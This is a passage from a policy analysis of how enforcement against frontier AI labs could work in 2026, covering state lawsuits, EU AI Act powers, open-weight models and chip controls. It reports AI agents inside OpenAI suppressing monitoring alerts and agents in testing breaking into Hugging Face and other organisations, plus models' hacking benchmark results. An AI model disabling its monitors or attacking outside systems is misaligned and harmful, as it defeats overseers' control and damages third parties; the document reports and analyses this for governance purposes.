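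Attorney General Rob Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other firms might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Nobody has shown that any firm has done this, and one that kept quiet would risk the same accusation of withholding information.

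### What the states had already done

California had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year earlier. The company needed the attorney general's consent to restructure, and he secured the commitments after an investigation of about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The Hugging Face break-in happened nine months later. OpenAI is as accountable a supplier as any in the earlier cases, but neither that nor its agreement with the state prevented the break-in.

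On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety, ignored expert warnings and falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. The state seeks damages and wants to hold Altman personally liable. A civil claim is a much milder threat than the arrests that gambling executives faced in 2006.

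More states then responded to the July break-in. Fifteen jointly demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta's investigation was public by early September.

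### The European Union's new powers

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

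The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, a more direct remedy than California has had against OpenAI's thin replies. A further regulation took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules, including how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how a company can respond before a fine.

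The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to the journalist Pisonero Hernández. Those 40 have to cover every advanced model on sale in Europe, and testing is only part of their job. A full investigation of one large lab would probably occupy a good share of them for months.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that he found the regulators very cooperative before August, but that they now expected companies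 to have their documents ready. Providers of the models that the law treats as posing the greatest risks got extra questions about how they assess and reduce those risks.

### Whether the law covers a laboratory test

In October the requests led to a dispute about how far the law reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents inadequate. Virkkunen confirmed, without naming the companies, that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a second round.

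Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research and testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That exemption makes sense for a university laboratory whose experiments stay on its own computers, but it fits badly here because the agents broke into other organisations' systems. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover a company's strongest models during testing, when some safeguards are off, but only once the company had added those safeguards and put the models on the market.

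Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack, but a company can report an incident as a precaution, so this doesn't settle whether the Act required the report.

Virkkunen disagrees with the lawyers. On 9 October she called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That day the Act's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's website. The Commission appears not to have fined any model supplier by early December. If a company refused to answer by claiming that its tests were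 exempt, the courts would have to decide.

### The Anthropic copyright settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is the largest that a frontier AI firm has agreed to pay. Three authors sued in August 2024 because Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. In September Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files.

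The settlement removed the files but left the models in place. Anthropic had changed how it acquired books before anyone sued. Early in 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain books, then bought printed copies in bulk and scanned them. The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused the change, although the company may have expected legal trouble.

The effect on other companies is harder to judge, because few publish what they train on and outsiders cannot count how many stopped using pirate libraries. Under the ruling, a firm could lawfully buy one copy of a book and scan it instead. Anthropic could also bear the settlement, which was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued the company.

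### Frontier AI laws and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed this, and no penalty under the Act appears to have been made public.

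California's November suit names the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance in its title. Those laws let the state challenge promises that OpenAI made before 2026. An unfair competition claim can also be based on breaches of other statutes, so the newer Act may still play a part. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the state can't enforce it until it takes effect in January 2027.

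The federal government has put more effort into restraining the states than into restraining the companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No federal agency appears to have sued a frontier AI firm over the incidents of 2026.

One federal action targeted a leading firm for being too restrictive. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to bar Anthropic from military supply chains after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, a small example of displacement. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measure against Anthropic in March.

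### What people did when a country blocked a chatbot

The only direct evidence of how AI users respond to enforcement comes from service blocks. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company cut off ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more fully, letting people object to it and adding an age check. The order achieved specific deterrence within a month because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers and could meet most of the demands cheaply.

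*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines the effects of Italy's ChatGPT block. It uses a difference-in-differences comparison of work posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered while ChatGPT was still unavailable. Searches for tools to bypass blocks rose, as did Italian use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

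The study measured code and not use of ChatGPT, so it can't confirm the obvious explanation for the return to normal, that programmers lost ChatGPT and then found a way back to it. Some may have gone back to working as they had five months earlier, before the chatbot existed. Others may have used Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology and was outside the order.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the research by Kreitmeir and Raschky, used data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the block raised or lowered output overall. The rise in searches and Tor use is stronger evidence of displacement, but it shows only that some people tried to get round the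 block and gives no diversion rate. GitHub users are also much better at evading blocks than most ChatGPT customers, so the share who evaded this one was probably lower among all users than among GitHub users.

Italy acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, days after it became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. DeepSeek's owners had told the Italian authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. In February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the regulator's request, but people who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

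Use fell after these measures, but a week of news coverage had caused a surge in downloads, and South Korean use was already dropping before the suspension as the novelty wore off. No published study seems to have compared the fall with the change in use in a country that had the same surge but no block.

DeepSeek also differs from ChatGPT in that its main model is open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. By the day before the Italian order, Microsoft was offering the model on its own servers, so users could switch to a supplier with offices in Milan and keep the same model. This was a good outcome for the privacy regulators, who objected to data going to China. It would not help a regulator who thought the model itself was dangerous, because less careful companies could host it too.

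### Which changes came before legal action

Several companies changed their practices or disclosed more during 2026. The order of events shows which of these steps enforcement could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability | Company |
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's effect on users | Authority |
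| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face break-in | Company |
| 30 July | Anthropic begins to disclose its own models' break-ins | Company |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | Authority |
| 24 August | EU sends its first requests; Alabama announces a subpoena | Authority |
| 26 August | METR, an independent evaluator, publishes its investigation of the OpenAI break-in | Outside body |
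| 10 September | Euronews reports that the EU has access to Anthropic's most powerful model | Company and authority |
| October | OpenAI reports that agents had disabled its monitoring | Company |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Authority |

Anthropic's limits on Mythos came before any of these legal steps. OpenAI's announcement came before any known legal step over the break-in, although Florida had already sued over a different product and kind of harm. Hugging Face also knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. Anthropic's disclosures began nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that Anthropic looked harder at its own tests after seeing what had happened at OpenAI.

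The law may still have had some influence before anyone enforced it. OpenAI notified the AI Office days before the office's powers were due to begin, and a company expecting a new regulator has good reason to start on friendly terms. METR's investigation cannot have been a response to the requests or the subpoena of 24 August, because nobody could have carried it out in two days.

The later changes are harder to attribute to a single cause. In its reply to California, OpenAI lists stronger safeguards across its research systems and a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from an AI system's instructions or goals. By then OpenAI faced subpoenas from at least two states, questions from the EU, bad publicity and a victim with grounds for complaint. It also had its own reason to act, because agents had attacked its internal systems as well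 as other people's. Any of these could have produced the changes.

The EU's access to Anthropic's model looks more like a result of enforcement, because it became public five weeks after the powers began. But Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before August, and the delay reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) suggests that the two sides were already negotiating. The new powers may have shortened those talks.

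General deterrence will be difficult to detect even with more time. Virkkunen said the first requests went to suppliers of the most advanced models around the world, so most companies that might serve as an unaffected comparison group have also been targets.

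## What the earlier cases imply for choosing AI enforcement targets

A court order against OpenAI could halt a training run, change how its staff use an unreleased model or remove a feature from ChatGPT. It would not stop someone from running a Chinese model on a rented server. "AI activity" covers at least four things: training frontier models, using them inside the firm that made them, selling access to them, and running open-weight models. These differ greatly in the features that separated the earlier cases, such as how easily users could switch and how much the target had to lose.

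### Training, internal use, sales and downloads

Training has the highest cost of entry. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. That covers only the hardware and energy for the run. A developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers. Epoch AI, whose database Poleg uses, reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

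Training could therefore be the first case in which expensive entry keeps an activity from recovering after enforcement. If a court stopped one lab from training, no newcomer would replace it in four weeks, the way kinoX.to replaced kino.to. Existing rivals would gain instead, by hiring its researchers and signing up its customers.

Internal use has no customers for enforcement to push to other suppliers. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal use, since OpenAI was still testing them. The obstacle here is detection, because outsiders rarely see what a lab does with an unreleased model. In Becker's terms, the chance of punishment is low however large the fine. But a lab is an accountable supplier with records that a court can demand. California's experience with OpenAI's redacted messages suggests that getting those records takes time.

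Selling access to AI models looks more like file hosting, because the seller needs servers, payment companies and a good reputation. Customers can switch easily. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Yet most paying customers do not seem to have switched. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison understates the use of Chinese models, since people can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

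Running an open-weight model is the activity that enforcement can least affect. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Anyone can also remove the safeguards. The developer may be fully accountable until it publishes. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and its rival MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, though like Brokat in the 1990s, they answer to governments other than the American one. After publication, nobody controls the copies of a model, just as nobody controlled the copies of PGP.

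### How far behind the open-weight models are

Action against a closed lab could keep a capability out of circulation for no longer than the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Three organisations have measured this lag. AISI compared models on hacking tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index, took the best open model on each day from January to May 2026, and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better than it.

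| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many subjects | The best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Several subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that the leading closed labs hold back some of their best models. It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a shorter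 one in 2026, but Epoch AI's overall figure grew from three months to four.

An average also hides differences in the skills that matter most to a regulator. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 also completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A model six months behind on ordinary tasks can therefore be further behind on the most dangerous capabilities, though not permanently.

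Capabilities also get cheaper quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. At these rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $77 and $200 in a year. Open models are often cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

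### Suing the leading firms

The most persuasive reason to concentrate on the leading firms, given by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that failures there could spread furthest. If a developer uses a faulty model to build its successors or to watch for intruders, the fault can affect systems that no regulator would have thought to test. The leading firms' systems also have the most users. Acting against these firms needs no new statute, since developers already owe a common-law duty of reasonable care, and California is relying on older laws against nuisance and deceptive business practices.

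The American advocacy group ARI (2026) wants a federal law, but part of its argument also supports lawsuits. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. Suing a developer over a broken commitment would raise the penalty it expects for breaking another. Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills suggests that a suit would also deter other firms if they resemble the mills more than poker sites, as frontier labs mostly do.

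The main objection to targeting leading labs is that users would switch to foreign or open-weight developers. If a court made a leading American lab remove a capability, customers could buy something similar from another American lab the same day and download it from a Chinese one within the year. Government reviews already have this gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

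The objection is weaker for frontier AI than it was for kino.to. A pirated film is the same wherever one watches it, but Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more reliable and more widely useful than open ones with similar scores. Many businesses would accept a restricted closed model rather than switch to an open one. People who want the forbidden capability are the most likely to leave, so the diversion rate among harmful users would probably be well above the average. The objection hardly applies to internal use, because an order to secure a testing environment takes nothing from customers and gives them no reason to leave.

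Lawsuits against leading firms are therefore better for changing how a lab behaves than for keeping a capability off the market. They also have to specify what the firm did wrong. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models using criteria it has not disclosed. If so, the blocked firm changes its plans, but its rivals learn very little about what to avoid.

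### Duties on every firm above a threshold

Before Ball joined the White House's science policy office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating firms instead of models. Their illustrative rule covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered firm's duties could range from publishing information about its risky activities to accepting oversight as close as a nuclear plant's. In between, it might have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. They do not choose among these options because their paper is about which firms a law should cover.

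Their case rests on the weakness of the usual alternative, covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, set the line at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the line. The line will also cover more and more ordinary models. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first model to cross it appeared in February 2025, and on current trends about 30 will have crossed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

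A rule about firms also covers what they do before a product exists, including testing, security and internal use, so it would have settled the dispute over whether the EU's law applies to OpenAI's laboratory. Because the rule applies to every large developer, no firm can complain, as OpenAI did, that the state has singled it out. Broad coverage mattered in the earlier cases too, because attackers turned to countries that had not joined the cybercrime treaty.

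Critics of such laws worry most about smaller firms, because the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the company. Suppose paperwork and audits cost $5 million a year. A firm at the $1 billion threshold would spend the equivalent of 0.5% of its research budget on them, while a firm with a $20 million research budget would spend the equivalent of 25%. Large firms might therefore welcome the rules as protection from competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, which suggests they expect to be able to tolerate it.

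A high threshold answers most of this objection, but it strengthens another, that the law would miss capable models below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training several of the leading Chinese open-weight models released between mid-2025 and January 2026 took 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a twentieth of SB 1047's threshold. A spending threshold might miss some of their developers too, and an American statute would be hard to enforce against them anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They fear that strict rules on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and doubt that such rules would work without close cooperation between governments. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

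Duties also need an enforcer. A Lawfare article proposes a self-regulatory body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and its decisions could be appealed to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The obvious risks are industry capture and excessive regulation. Its advantage would be expertise, which the EU's 40 AI safety staff will struggle to match. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, also describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

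### Chips and cloud computing

Caputo (2025) explains why computing power looks like a good chokepoint. Developers long improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and each new generation needed far more chips than the last. Chips are scarce, so a regulator can see who is collecting them. The amount of computing also roughly predicts a model's capability, which gives governments time to prepare. The burden falls on a few large companies rather than on their users.

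Caputo then argues that this case is weakening, because pretraining no longer drives progress as much as it did. Newer models gain much of their ability from later stages of training and from using more computing power on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini, released only months after the full-size o1, matched it in mathematics and coding.

American export controls offer the best test of the idea so far. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls as one of two shocks to Chinese developers, along with the release of ChatGPT a month later. Less than four years after the controls began, Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

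Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a developer half a year behind the leaders needed only a small fraction of their computing. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in training. GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, used about 11 times as many. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released six and a half months before Kimi K2.5, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many, and scored slightly lower. Grok 4 is an extreme comparison, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for that model speculative.

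Followers may save in other ways. They can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). In principle they should also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this prediction against the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock market listings, and found that MiniMax fitted it and Z.ai did not. With so few companies to compare, the question remains open. If followers do depend heavily on the leaders, restricting the leaders would slow the followers too, whereas movie2k.to was never slowed in this way.

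None of this proves that the chip controls failed. Nobody can observe how China's developers would have done with free access to the best chips, so a difference-in-differences comparison is impossible. With that access, they might have caught up or moved ahead. Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest hacking tasks are consistent with controls that still have an effect. So is the small revenue of Chinese firms, which need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A shortage of money could explain both equally well, and Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to have funding trouble before anyone else. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a fair precedent, since they probably delayed ordinary users without stopping determined ones.

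Cloud companies are a separate chokepoint, since a government could forbid them to host a dangerous open-weight model, much as PayPal closed the accounts of attack-for-hire sites. Most casual users would give up or accept another model. But the rest would need only one willing host abroad, just as one block builder kept Tornado Cash usable. Some could run the model on their own computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Pressure on chip and cloud companies is therefore most effective against training and large-scale sales, and least effective against a small group that already has the weights.

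### Whether a lawsuit punishes disclosure

California's use of OpenAI's own disclosures against it may lead other firms to publish less or to search less thoroughly for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that a law covering only firms whose models showed dangerous properties would give firms a reason not to look for those properties. For now, the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

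Aviation regulators decades ago faced the problem that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. After Denmark gave its air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, their reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds. This is strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept controllers quiet, but weaker evidence about companies, because a controller gains nothing from an error, while an AI lab may have saved time and money by skimping on the safeguard that failed.

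Concealing a data breach probably harmed Uber far more than reporting it promptly would have. In 2016 hackers stole the details of 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. It later paid American states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

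Suppose reporting an incident would bring a firm $10 million in legal costs, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. Hiding it costs less on average unless the penalty on discovery is above $50 million. A regulator can make reporting the better choice by raising that penalty, raising the chance of discovery or reducing penalties for firms that report. Penalizing firms equally whether or not they report gives the worst result.

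Punishing firms need not stop them from reporting honestly. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that fines led paper mills to understate their pollution, though reporting was compulsory and inspectors could check it. California has required large AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but the EU's power over laboratory tests is in dispute, and few outsiders can inspect a lab. Incidents with no outside victim are the most likely to go unreported. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would still have noticed its break-in, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known that agents had disabled the company's own monitoring.

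California's complaint is defensible on these grounds where it targets misleading promises and withheld records. It will be worse for openness if a court bases the penalty mainly on incidents that OpenAI voluntarily reported.

### A worked example

Suppose courts order every closed lab to stop selling a model that writes working attacks on software, and six months later an open-weight model can write them equally well. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the order, criminals use the closed models for 100 attacks a month, each doing one unit of harm.

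For the first six months the criminals have only weaker tools, and a fifth of the attacks continue, so the diversion rate d is 0.2. If the harm per attack is unchanged, total harm falls from 100 units a month to 20, and the order prevents 480 units of harm over that period. If the courts had bound only one lab and its rivals had sold much the same product, d might have been 0.8, and the order would then have prevented 120 units.

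Then the open-weight model arrives, and d rises to 0.7. Nobody monitors its users or can ban them, so each attack does more damage. If r/t, the ratio of harm at the replacement to harm at the target, is 1.5, the harm is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it would have been without the order, or 5 extra units a month. At that rate, the extra harm would take eight years to cancel the 480 units that the order prevented. If the ratio is 3, the harm rises to 2.1 times its old level and cancels them in about four and a half months.

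The conclusion depends mostly on r/t, which nobody has measured for AI. The example also assumes that no criminal would have left the closed labs without the order. Some would have left anyway, because the open model is cheaper and nobody checks how they use it, so the later losses caused by the order are smaller than in the example.

How defenders use the six months matters as much as the arithmetic. AISI describes the lag as time for them to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. An order that also took the capability from defenders would waste that time. During OpenAI's break-in, according to The Next Web, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. An order that limited sales to approved security teams, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos, would probably save more than a complete ban.

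### Harm that does not depend on the number of users

The formula multiplies the amount of activity by the harm per unit. That works for piracy, gambling and money laundering, where each additional user does roughly as much damage as the last, but not for a frontier developer, which could cause great harm before it has any customers. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that had no users. Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples, such as a spy who steals a secret training method, or an employee who sabotages the systems meant to keep a lab safe. Halving the number of ChatGPT users would not prevent any of these harms.

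For harm of this kind, the sensible measure is the chance that at least one lab has a serious accident. Suppose five labs each run an independent 2% risk in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A lawsuit that halved the risk only at the leading lab would lower that chance to 8.7%, while a rule that halved the risk at all five would lower it to 4.9%.

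This supports duties on every large developer, but it still leaves room for lawsuits against a single one, because some labs are riskier than others. Suing a lab with a 10% risk would achieve far more than suing a careful one. A suit that only slowed the leader might push its rivals to hurry and raise their risk. If a suit scared all five labs into improving their security, though, it would have the same effect as a rule that applied to them all.

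AI also differs from the earlier cases in a way that favours enforcement, because a model loses value as better ones appear and its owners must keep spending to stay near the frontier. A song copied from Napster in 2000 sounds the same today, so the supply of pirated music could only grow. Governments cannot recall weights that developers have already published, but they can still influence whether anyone trains and publishes the next set.

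Finally, authorities wanted to stop most of the earlier activities, but hardly any government wants to stop frontier AI. Most want the same firms to continue more carefully, so Telegram and Binance are closer models than Megaupload. But suspect money kept reaching Binance's customers while two outside monitors were working inside the company.
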